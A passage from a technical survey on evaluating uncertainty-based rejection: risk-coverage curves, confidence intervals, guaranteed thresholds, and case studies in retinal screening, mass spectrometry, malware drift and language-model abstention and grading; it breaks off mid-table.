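The sorting in step 2 matters because the cutoff also depends on the sample. Suppose an analyst retains the 50 most confident of 1,000 predictions, and all 50 are correct but the next five are wrong. Resampling only the retained 50 gives an error of zero every time. If the analyst resamples and re-sorts all 1,000, at least one of the five wrong predictions enters the retained set in nearly half of the resamples.

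To compare two uncertainty scores, the analyst should use the same draws for both and compute an interval for the difference. With cross-validation, the analyst should keep the draws and the sorting within each fold. The interval still leaves out the variation from retraining the networks.

If several images come from one patient, the analyst should draw patients instead of images. Anglin's approximate formula for texts by the same writer also applies here. With B images per patient and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes for one patient's images, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(B − 1). For 30 images per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so 50 images carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

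The bootstrap can only reproduce errors that are already in the test set. At 50% coverage, the ensemble's cutoff is more than 200 ranks away from its first error, so practically every resample has an error rate of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call such intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about unobserved cases. The analyst should instead report the exact binomial upper limit, which is about 0.65% at this coverage.

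F1 has no simple exact interval. Anglin suggests adding one invented case to each of the four groups (correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and misses) before resampling. In simulations with 10% positives, intervals from this method contained the true F1 about 95% of the time. With samples of 30 to 100, intervals from the ordinary bootstrap rarely contained it 90% of the time.

Comparing fold averages with a standard test is riskier. Albzour and Lam ran a paired t-test on the five pairs of AURCs and got a p-value of 0.028, but they advised caution because the folds share training data. In ten-fold simulations, Zeng, Li and colleagues (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, 2026) found that tests that ignore this overlap gave false positives 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. Of the 210 biomedical studies they reviewed,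 97% had used such tests.

Albzour and Lam put more weight on the ensemble's lower AURC in all five folds. This is only moderate evidence, because even if the folds were independent, which they are not, one of two equally good classifiers would have the lower AURC in all five one time in 16.

### Where to stop the curve

A published discard curve should show, under each point, the number of inputs retained, the number of errors among them and the number of inputs from the rarest class. It should have an interval at each point and stop where the rarest class has too few inputs left for a useful measurement. The analyst should choose the minimum number of inputs for that class before seeing the curve, and compute MF, DI and any area only over the part of the curve that remains.

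The minimum depends on how much precision the user needs. According to Anglin, estimating a recall of 90% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 40 positive cases, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 145. Forty is a reasonable default for a plot. The minimum also depends on the metric. André and colleagues tested intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that they needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases to be reliable. Metrics that average over classes with equal weight needed more cases than metrics that count every case equally.

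Under this rule, the Pap smear curve for a single fold would have to stop once nine normal cells were discarded, because each fold contains only about 48. Sorting within each fold and then adding the counts across folds starts the curve at 242 normal cells, so it can run long enough to be useful.

### Missed cases among retained retinal photographs

Screening programmes worry most about serious cases that the system wrongly accepts as healthy. Toure and Stephens used these errors as their measure when comparing sorting keys on retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections and tested on 7,948, with no patient in both training and test data. Of the test photographs, 1,777 had one of the two grades that need treatment, which they call critical, and the other 6,171 had one of the two safe grades.

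The miss rate here is the share of retained critical cases that the network classifies as safe. Confusing the two critical grades does not count as a miss, since the patient would be treated either way.

The network missed 655 critical cases when it deferred nothing. The next table shows the results at 80% coverage, when a human reader reviews about 1,590 photographs. Most of the counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates. "Corrected variance" is the paper's key that offsets boundary suppression.

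| Sorting key | Critical cases deferred | Critical cases retained | Missed among retained | Miss rate among retained | Missed as a share of all 1,777 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 1,777 | 655 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Corrected variance | 484 | 1,293 | 390 | 30.2% | 22.0% |
| Mutual information | 594 | 1,183 | 401 | 33.9% | 22.6% |
| Entropy | 748 | 1,029 | 413 | 40.1% | 23.2% |

Deferring by entropy reduces the number of missed cases from 655 to about 413, but the published miss rate rises, so entropy seems less safe than no deferral. The rate rises because entropy also defers about 506 critical cases that the network had classified correctly, which removes them from the denominator. Corrected variance beats entropy by ten percentage points on the published rate, but it misses only about 23 fewer cases out of 1,777.

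Toure and Stephens see it as an advantage that corrected variance defers fewer critical cases. This helps only if human readers make mistakes or deferral delays treatment. If readers missed 10% of the critical cases they received, total misses would be about 438 for corrected variance, 460 for mutual information and 488 for entropy. Corrected variance would still have the fewest misses, by a wider margin than with perfect readers. Referral studies should therefore report the number of deferred critical cases alongside the miss rate and state what they assume about the readers.

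Toure and Stephens resampled the test set 200 times and report a miss rate for corrected variance of 0.302 ± 0.013, which they describe as a 95% interval. But the standard error of a rate of 0.302 among 1,293 cases is itself 0.013, so the published range appears to be one standard error on each side. A 95% interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.33 for corrected variance and from about 0.31 to 0.37 for mutual information, so the two overlap. An interval for the paired difference would be a better test, because both keys sort the same photographs.

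### When the area and the miss rate disagree

The sorting key with the lowest average miss rate over all coverages may not have the lowest miss rate at the coverage a clinic would use. This happened when Toure and Stephens switched to dropout. One of their keys, cross-boundary epistemic confusion (CBEC), is high when repeated runs shift probability back and forth between a safe grade and a critical one.

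| Sorting key, with dropout | Average miss rate over all coverages | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CBEC | 0.197 | 0.316 |
| Entropy | 0.249 | 0.294 |
| Corrected variance | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.459 |

CBEC has the best average, but entropy has the lower miss rate at 80% coverage. The plot's caption describes CBEC as ahead at every coverage, which is inconsistent with these figures. Entropy's lead at 80% is only about two points, and each miss rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Corrected variance and mutual information are almost tied on average but seven points apart at 80%.

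Like AURC, the average includes low coverages that a clinic is unlikely to use. Few critical cases may remain at those coverages, and those that do are often cases the network confidently classifies as healthy. With the original Bayesian network, entropy had a miss rate of 0.401 at 80% coverage but an average of 0.604, which implies an average of about 0.66 at coverages below 80%.

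## Mass spectra and malware, and thresholds that must hold on new data

A user can turn a discard curve into a rule for new inputs by picking the smallest discard fraction with an acceptable error, then rejecting every new input whose uncertainty score is above the cutoff for that fraction. Kondylatos and colleagues, for example, suggest using uncertainty thresholds to reject the less accurate wildfire forecasts. The cutoff score stays fixed, so the error and the share of inputs rejected can both change when the data change.

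### Why the chosen threshold looks too good

A threshold chosen for its low measured error may have a higher true error, because the measurement at each point on the curve includes sampling noise. Suppose the target is 5%, and a threshold with a true error rate of 7% retains 100 inputs. The measured rate is 5% or lower 29% of the time, so this threshold often passes when it should fail. Searching the whole curve for the highest coverage that passes gives many thresholds a chance to pass by luck. The search only accepts points with a measured error of at most 5%, so the chosen point meets the target whatever its true error rate is.

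In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated choosing the loosest threshold with a measured error of at most 5% on 200 calibration predictions (those set aside for choosing a threshold), then applying it to 5,000 new predictions from the same source. The new error exceeded 5% in 49% of trials when the model was wrong 10% of the time overall, and in 73% when it was wrong 30% of the time. If the measured error were too low as often as it was too high, the new error would exceed the target in about half the trials. The 73% is higher because the search favors thresholds whose measured error is low by chance.

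A fresh test set would reveal the problem but wouldn't provide a better threshold. A safer rule accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the target, with an allowance for the number of thresholds tried. Gogulapati applied this rule to a classifier of small photographs with an overall error rate of 7.1%. Before looking at the calibration labels, Gogulapati fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and divided a 5% chance of a mistake equally among them.

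With entropy as the score and a 5% target, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images. Of these, 15 were wrongly classified, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 4.0%. On 10,000 test images, the threshold accepted 84.8% with an error rate of 2.05%. A looser threshold accepted 94.0% of the test images with an error rate of 4.45%, so the guarantee reduced coverage by about nine points here. But the looser threshold had an error rate of 5.3% on the calibration images, so nobody could have known in advance that it would meet the target. Smaller calibration sets reduced test coverage further, to 80.6% with 500 images and 70.8% with 250.

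The amount of data needed also depends on the type of limit. With 200 calibration points and a 10% chance of a mistake divided among 200 thresholds, Zhou and Wang calculated that the exact binomial limit can certify a 5% target after 149 accepted predictions without an error. Hoeffding's limit, the general one that gave a 19-point margin for 50 inputs, would need 1,520, so it can't certify that target with only 200 points. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes checking the thresholds one at a time in an order fixed beforehand, which also saves data. If the analyst stops at the first failure, each check can use the full permitted chance of a mistake.

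### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures them. Chemists use the resulting spectrum to identify the molecule, but in broad surveys of biological samples they can assign a structure to only about 10% of the signals. *When should we trust the annotation?* tests whether uncertainty scores can pick out the identifications that a machine-learning system gets right.

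The test set has 17,556 spectra from 2,998 molecules, none of them structurally close to a training molecule. A neural network predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 probabilities, each for the presence of one chemical substructure. The system then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules with the right chemical formula by their similarity to the fingerprint. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the true molecule was among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates. An ensemble of five simple networks was correct for 13%, 27% and 48% of spectra. Five transformers, a more powerful type of network, reached 17%, 36% and 57%.

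The next table gives the relative AURC (0 for the oracle, 1 for random rejection) of several scores for the simple networks.

| Uncertainty score | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged candidate probabilities | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| One minus the top candidate's probability | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |
| Disagreement among the networks about the candidates | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
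| Variation in the leading candidates' ranks | 0.473 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.453 | 0.390 |
| Entropy of the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.911 |
| Distance from the training spectra | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.929 |

Entropy over the candidates was the best score overall. The top candidate's probability was nearly as good for exact matches and needs only one network. Variation in rank did best for the top 20, where a candidate has to stay on the list but doesn't have to come first.

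Fingerprint entropy was almost useless because a correct identification depends on the competing candidates. If two candidates share the same substructures, the fingerprint gives no basis for choosing between them, even when the network is nearly certain about every substructure and the entropy is therefore low. Fingerprint entropy did much better, at 0.367, when the loss measured how closely the predicted fingerprint resembled the true one. But the result worsened to 0.818 when the researchers first rounded each predicted probability to 0 or 1. The unrounded loss and the entropy both depend on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, and much of their agreement came from that shared dependence.

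Distance from the training data also did poorly in Gogulapati's study. Its error-detection AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.92 for entropy, and with 250 calibration images it yielded no certified threshold for the 5% target.

Counting the candidates takes no computation, but how well the count works depends on how the benchmark builds its candidate lists. Every list includes the true molecule, so a list of 20 or fewer candidates always gives a correct top-20 result. When the researchers selected candidates by mass instead of formula, nearly every list reached the cap of 256. The relative AURC of the candidate count then rose to between 0.97 and 1.02, no better than random rejection.

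### A threshold with a guarantee

The researchers set their thresholds with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

1. Split the test set into two halves of 8,778 spectra, one for calibration and one for evaluation.
2. Sort the calibration spectra by uncertainty and choose a threshold in the list.
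3. Count the accepted spectra and the errors among them.
4. Compute the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with only a tiny probability, δ′.
5. If the limit is below the target, try a threshold that accepts more spectra. Otherwise try one that accepts fewer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, halving the search range each time, and keep the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

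Because the search halves the range each time, it checks at most 14 thresholds. The researchers allowed a total error probability of 0.001 for the search, so δ′ is 0.001/14, or about 0.00007. At this level, even a threshold with no errors must accept at least 91 calibration spectra before its limit falls below 10%.

The true error rate among accepted spectra is guaranteed to be no higher than the target, with a probability of at least 99.9% over the draw of calibration spectra. This guarantee applies to the average over all accepted spectra, not to any single molecule, and it assumes that the calibration and new spectra are independent draws from the same population.

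Here are the results for the transformers on the evaluation half. Each cell gives the coverage, followed by the observed error rate.

| Target error | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None certified | 7.7%, 6.8% | 15.5%, 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.8%, 5.7% | 9.2%, 10.0% | 32.7%, 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.1%, 13.1% | 15.0%, 17.0% | 42.5%, 17.4% |
| 25% | 7.3%, 20.5% | 23.0%, 22.0% | 51.9%, 22.2% |
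| 30% | 8.7%, 24.5% | 28.1%, 26.2% | 64.9%, 28.0% |
| 40% | 13.1%, 38.7% | 41.4%, 37.3% | 88.4%, 37.7% |
| 50% | 18.3%, 47.6% | 55.8%, 47.1% | 99.97%, 42.8% |

Every observed error is below its target, and the margin is widest where few spectra remain. At 1.8% coverage, only 158 spectra are left, with nine errors among them.

The researchers attribute the low coverage for exact matches to the difficulty of the task, in which most top candidates are wrong. The ranking also limits coverage. The oracle could accept the 17% of spectra that the transformers identify correctly, with no errors, whereas the real score accepts 1.8% at a target of 15%. No score could close this gap completely, since molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement can produce almost identical spectra.

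The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because each molecule has about six spectra on average. If the researchers split the spectra at random without keeping each molecule's spectra together, a molecule with six spectra would have a 97% chance of appearing in both halves. The evaluation half would then mostly test new spectra of molecules already in the calibration half. As with several images from one patient, the repeats also reduce the effective sample size. If the outcomes for one molecule's spectra had a correlation of 0.5, 8,778 spectra would be equivalent to only about 2,500 independent ones, and the true limits would be wider. Splitting the data by molecule would be more suitable for a chemist who expects new molecules.

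### Malware classifiers month by month

A random split can't show what happens when the data change, so Herzog and colleagues kept their Android apps in chronological order. Their main dataset, Hypercube, has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Each classifier first trained on the apps from 2021. In every later month it classified the new apps, received the correct labels for 400 of its uncertain cases, and was updated. Herzog and colleagues used the first half of 2022 to set the first rejection threshold and reported results for the following 30 months. They tested sixteen combinations of classifier and uncertainty score.

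They measured ranking within each month in two ways. One was e-AURC, the measure at issue in the dispute over AURC and AUGRC. The other was the share of the month's errors found among the 400 most uncertain apps that month. Choosing 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the errors on average. They also computed F1 on the apps left after rejection. To assess stability, they estimated the monthly trends in F1, error-detection AUROC and the share of apps rejected.

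They set the rejection threshold without using labels. At the start of each month, they chose the threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The table shows six of the sixteen combinations. The conformal score measures how typical an app is of its predicted class, and the neighbour score compares an app with similar labelled ones.

| Classifier and score | F1 | e-AURC × 100 | Errors among the 400 most uncertain | F1 after rejection | Share rejected | Error-detection AUROC, first and last six months |
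|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, decision margin | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 43.6% | 10.3% | 0.74, 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, top-class | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 31.1% | 9.9% | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, conformal | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 45.4% | 11.4% | 0.71, 0.61 |
| HCC, top-class | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, neighbour score | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 43.2% | 16.2% | 0.62, 0.48 |
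| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 42.5% | 12.7% | 0.56, 0.51 |

Good detection doesn't guarantee good ranking, but the two often go together. DRMD had the best F1, but DeepDrebin had the best e-AURC. The gap in ranking depends on the measure. DRMD trailed by 0.87 points on e-AURC but only 0.26 on AUGRC, and it found slightly more of the errors among its 400 most uncertain apps. Its weakness was its most confident predictions. Of the top 1%, 13.0% were wrong, whereas a typical classifier was wrong on about 8% of all apps. On two of the three older datasets that Herzog and colleagues also tested, versions of DeepDrebin led on both F1 and e-AURC.

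CADE's distance score had the most serious problem at the confident end. The error rate was 16.8% among the 1% of apps closest to the training data, and it stayed above the rate for random discarding until coverage reached about 35%. New malware that resembles familiar apps would produce this pattern, because a distance score assigns such apps low uncertainty.

Rejection lowered F1 for nine of the sixteen combinations. As with the wildfire forecasts, rejecting inputs by even an informative score can lower F1 if the rejected inputs have fewer errors per correct detection than the full set. At an F1 of 39.1%, that means fewer than about 3.1 errors per correct detection. The two HCC rows come from the same predictions, and the score that ranked errors worse gave the higher F1 after rejection. It also rejected more apps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which apps each score chose.

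### How ranking and rejection changed over time

On Hypercube, F1 fell for all sixteen combinations, by between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points a month. Error-detection AUROC also fell for 13 of them. In the last six months, HCC's neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.48, so the apps it rejected were no more likely to be misclassified than those it accepted.

F1 does not always decline like this. It was almost flat on one of the older datasets and mostly rose on another. But F1 can rise while the uncertainty scores get worse at ranking errors. On AndroZoo, one of the older datasets, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its error-detection AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Someone who tracked only F1 would have trusted the uncertainty scores more as they got worse.

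The share rejected at a fixed threshold changed even more. Herzog and colleagues also set thresholds once, on the first half of 2022, to reject 400 apps a month. DeepDrebin then rejected an average of 104 apps a month, and HCC with its neighbour score rejected 1,159. Both classifiers received the same stream of apps, so the difference comes from how their scores changed as the apps changed and the classifiers updated. Resetting the threshold every month brought the averages to 333 for DeepDrebin and 570 for HCC.

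Resetting the threshold this way controls the analysts' workload but not the error among accepted apps. A threshold that rejected exactly 400 apps every month would still accept more errors if the ranking got worse. Most combinations also drifted further below the intended share over time, because six months of past scores don't perfectly predict the next month's.

### When a guarantee meets different data

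Herzog and colleagues did not set a target error, so their results don't show how often a guaranteed threshold would fail. Zhou and Wang tested this with six simulated groups that differed in their error rates and scores. When they mixed all six groups in both calibration and test data, the error at a threshold based on the exact binomial limit never exceeded the 10% target in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the error exceeded the target in 27 trials, although the guarantee allows this in at most 10% of trials on average.

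They found the same problem in a detector of AI-generated images, calibrated on some image generators and tested on others. With a 20% target, the threshold never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. A guarantee that holds for a mixture may not hold for its hardest component, and new data may consist mostly of that component.

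One remedy is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and use the strictest. In the simulation, this reduced failures at the 10% target from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method also has no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration data.

The thresholds for mass spectra could fail in a similar way. When the researchers removed the cap of 256 candidates, the transformers' top-20 success rate fell from 56.9% to 47.7%. A threshold that still accepted nearly every spectrum would then have an error rate of about 52%, above its 50% target. Longer lists tend to raise the entropy, so the threshold would probably reject some of the harder spectra, but the original guarantee would no longer apply. The problem is more serious when the molecule is missing from the database, because every candidate is then wrong. The benchmark contains no such spectra, so researchers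 can't use it to measure how uncertain the system would be about them.

### What monitoring can detect without labels

Of Herzog and colleagues' measures, only the share rejected and its trend need no labels, so a user can track them every day. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists other label-free signals, including changes in the inputs, the scores and how often several models disagree.

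These signals can't show whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose malware authors start to use a combination of app permissions that was previously harmless. If the combination remains equally common, the inputs, scores and share rejected all stay the same, but the predictions are now wrong. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) simulated such changes for models of tabular data. On nine of ten datasets, the detector's AUROC was within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed, even though accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. A shift in the class mix, by contrast, often triggered the detector but barely affected accuracy. Labels are therefore worth collecting after an alarm, but the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the threshold still works.

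*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that unlabelled data can be used to estimate how far the class mix has shifted, assuming the inputs within each class stay the same. Testing whether the outcomes for given inputs have changed requires new labels, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

Those labels must include accepted predictions. In the malware study, analysts label apps whose classifications are uncertain, which helps with retraining but doesn't give a representative sample of the accepted apps. A random sample of accepted predictions avoids this bias. If 400 of them contain 12 errors, the measured error rate is 3% and its 95% upper limit is about 4.8%, just low enough to support a 5% target. A user who repeats the check every month also has to limit false alarms over the whole period. *Prediction-Powered Risk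 Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this by treating monitoring as one continuing test of whether the error has risen too far above its original level. Checking the ranking also requires a random sample of rejected predictions, to see whether they still have a higher error rate than the accepted ones.

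## Language models that may decline to answer

Checking predictions is harder when they are free text. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both right, so a grader has to judge each answer before we can draw a discard curve. Some questions also have no answer, and a good model should decline to answer them. In a recent test of trained language models, changing the grader moved the curve more than changing the training method did.

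### Scores, graders and refusals

Uncertainty scores for text can come from token probabilities. A language model writes its answer in word fragments called tokens and gives each one a probability. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. It shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Scores can also come from agreement among samples, where the user asks the same question several times and measures how many answers match. The easiest score to obtain is stated confidence, a number that the model writes after its answer when the prompt asks for one.

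None of these scores is reliably best. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven scores on four small models and three sets of 100 factual questions, with people judging the answers. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence, a measure of agreement, token probability and the probability that the model gave to its own answer being true each came first three times. With so few questions, some of these wins may be due to chance.

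A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), 13 models assessed their own work in 17,420 predictions. Their average confidence was only 0.005 higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and in 21 of 52 model-dataset pairs, average confidence was higher for wrong answers.

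A model that refuses 400 of 1,000 questions has already discarded them, so its curve starts at 60% coverage. Comparing it with a model that answers everything is fair only at 60% coverage or less. AURC also doesn't depend on whether a removed question had an answer, so it can't distinguish a justified refusal from a needless one.

### Abstaining on scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests six language models on two tasks. In SciFact, the model classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. In PubMedQA, the model uses a paper's abstract to answer a biomedical question with yes, no or maybe.

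The language model splits each claim or question into conditions that must hold. A separate model, the same one throughout, measures how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and fixed rules turn the results into a verdict. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, so it comes from the separate model, not the language model under test. The table gives the error at three levels of coverage, with the error at full coverage calculated as one minus the accuracy.

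| Model | PubMedQA: 100%, 90%, 80% coverage | SciFact: 100%, 90%, 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0%, 45.1%, 46.3% | 60.5%, 55.1%, 49.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5%, 54.2%, 56.0% | 60.5%, 56.1%, 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0%, 57.5%, 59.0% | 60.0%, 56.1%, 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0%, 63.3%, 61.9% | 60.0%, 55.6%, 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5%, 65.1%, 66.3% | 59.5%, 54.9%, 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0%, 67.5%, 65.6% | 60.5%, 55.9%, 50.6% |

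The paper concludes that abstaining substantially reduces error on both tasks. On PubMedQA, however, the error at 90% and 80% coverage is higher than at full coverage for all six models. The AURCs, between 0.39 and 0.46, are below the full-coverage errors, so the error probably falls at lower coverage. The rises are small, and every accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The six models also share the same questions and the same separate model, so their results aren't independent. Still, these results give no evidence that using the score to discard the first fifth of the questions works better than discarding them at random.

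The SciFact errors do fall, but they were unusually easy to rank. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, so that the system always answered "not enough information", its accuracy was 100%. When they forced it to commit to an answer, its accuracy was zero. Every claim in the test must therefore have had insufficient evidence, so the score only had to place one kind of verdict above the other two, which it did almost perfectly. For a system that is right 39.5% of the time, the oracle's error at 80% coverage is 1 − 0.395/0.8, or 50.6%, the same as the table's figure for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The result doesn't show whether the score can separate a correct "supported" from a wrong one, which a scientist would want to know.

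### Better ranking or better answers?

Luo and colleagues trained language models to lower AURC directly, using the reward based on AURC weights described earlier. The model answers 48 questions 32 times each and states its confidence each time. The training program ranks all 1,536 answers by confidence to set the weights.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They also trained the model separately on mathematics problems. The table compares the resulting AURCs with those from training with two other rewards. One gives credit only for correct answers, and the other also penalises confidence that doesn't match correctness.

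| Training reward | HotPotQA | Other tasks, after HotPotQA | Mathematics | Other tasks, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The AURC reward did best in every column, and also on HotPotQA with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead is less certain than the table shows, because the lead over the calibration reward shrank from 0.07 to 0.03 when Luo and colleagues repeated the HotPotQA test five times with slightly random answers.

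Most of the gain came from better ranking, since the error at full coverage was about the same for all three rewards. Luo and colleagues also compared the models on only the HotPotQA questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, which removes differences in accuracy. The average stated confidence was 0.89 on right answers and 0.52 on wrong ones with the AURC reward, 0.45 and 0.39 with the calibration reward, and 1.00 and 0.98 with the correctness reward.

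Much of this information was available without the AURC reward. When Luo and colleagues scored the model trained only for correctness by agreement among eight answers instead of by stated confidence, its AURC on HotPotQA fell from 0.56 to 0.37. This was lower than the 0.44 that the model trained with the AURC reward achieved with stated confidence. With agreement, the AURC-trained model reached 0.35, so its lead over the correctness-trained model shrank from 0.12 to 0.02. The main benefit of the AURC reward seems to be that one answer with a stated confidence now provides part of the information that previously required eight answers.

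The improvement was not enough for a demanding application. On medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues chose a confidence threshold to reach 75% accuracy. The model with the AURC reward then answered 38 of the test questions (3.0%) and got 30 of them right (78.9%). The 95% Wilson interval for that accuracy runs from 64% to 89%, so the model's true accuracy may be below the target.

### When the grader is wrong

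Luo and colleagues used a language model to grade four of the tasks outside the HotPotQA training, then regraded the same answers with two others. The AURC of the model with the new reward was 0.46 under the first grader, 0.56 under the second and 0.59 under the third. Its lead over the model with the correctness reward fell from 0.05 to 0.03 and then 0.02. The methods ranked in the same order under all three graders, but a reader comparing AURCs from two papers with different graders could easily mistake the effect of the grader for progress.

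Random grading mistakes flatten the results. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader reverses a share p of its verdicts at random, the measured AUROC is

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p,

as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives. With p at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The better score still wins, by less.

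Grading mistakes also keep the measured error on the discard curve from falling below a certain level. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time, a true error of 1% in the retained set is measured as 5.9%. AURC is especially sensitive to grading mistakes on confident answers, as it was to wrong labels in the image datasets.

Grading mistakes are more dangerous when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, because they can change which score performs best. Length is the best-documented case. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". A common grader computes an F1 from the words the two texts share. Precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.29, and with the usual cutoff of 0.5 the grader marks a correct answer wrong. The longer answer also has a lower total token probability, so a discard test removes it early, and the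 curve falls even though the answer was correct.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with seven graders, eight kinds of uncertainty score, four models and four sets of questions. They included answer length as a score. Length was competitive with the other scores when answers were graded by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading. Four people also judged each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most. This is good evidence that the high ranking of length was an artefact. It doesn't show that language models are neutral graders, and Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as grader and as part of the uncertainty score could inflate the result.

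Ilia and Aziz found that poor graders lower the ranking of the best scores most. With graders that agreed well with people, the truly best score ranked between first and about second on average. With poor graders, its average rank was worse than fourth in nine of the 12 combinations. The three exceptions were those in which token probability was truly best. Poor graders may favour token probability because both reward short or predictable wording.

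Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to 2026. Grading was automatic in 61 of them, and only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgements.

Discarding the verdicts a grader is least sure of helps only a little. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a risk–coverage curve to language-model graders, and even with its best score, 14.7% of the verdicts in the most trusted half were wrong. Having people grade a random sample is more useful, because it shows how large the grader's bias is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a limited set of human labels to correct the estimates. In its comparisons of models, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the grader was substantially biased. For a discard curve, the human sample should include plenty of confident answers.

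### Errors of unequal cost

Even a perfect grader does not measure how harmful a wrong answer is. *UtilityBench* contains 15,000 questions, half answerable and half requiring a refusal, and sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses that question's penalty, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points.

*UtilityBench* proves that two systems with right and wrong answers at the same confidence ranks have the same AURC, however harmful their errors are. For example, suppose two systems answer the same ten questions, and both have errors at ranks 2 and 9. One error has a harm of 1, like a slip in a practice exercise, and the other has a harm of 50, like a wrong drug dose. System A is confident about the minor error and unsure about the serious one, and System B is the reverse, but their AURC is the same.

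| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the error at rank 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of the error at rank 9 | 50 | 1 |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 20% | 20% |
| AURC | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Average cost per answer at 50% coverage | 0.2 | 10 |
| Average cost per answer at full coverage | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A user who retains half the answers suffers 50 times as much harm with B. Metrics computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers, including e-AURC, cannot detect this difference.

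AURC can also rank the more harmful system higher. Suppose system C's only error is the more harmful one, at rank 9, and system D's only error is the less harmful one, at rank 2. AURC ranks C higher because its error comes later. *UtilityBench*'s own measure, UtilityAUC, averages the points over all levels of coverage and scales them from 0 to 1. It ranks D higher whenever the penalty for the more harmful error is above about 10.3.

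These reversals of AURC are proved mathematically. *UtilityBench* instead measured reversals between UtilityAUC and accuracy on the answerable questions. The main test scored each response only as an answer or a refusal, without a finer confidence ranking. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions refused | Both halves together | UtilityAUC |
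|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.730 |
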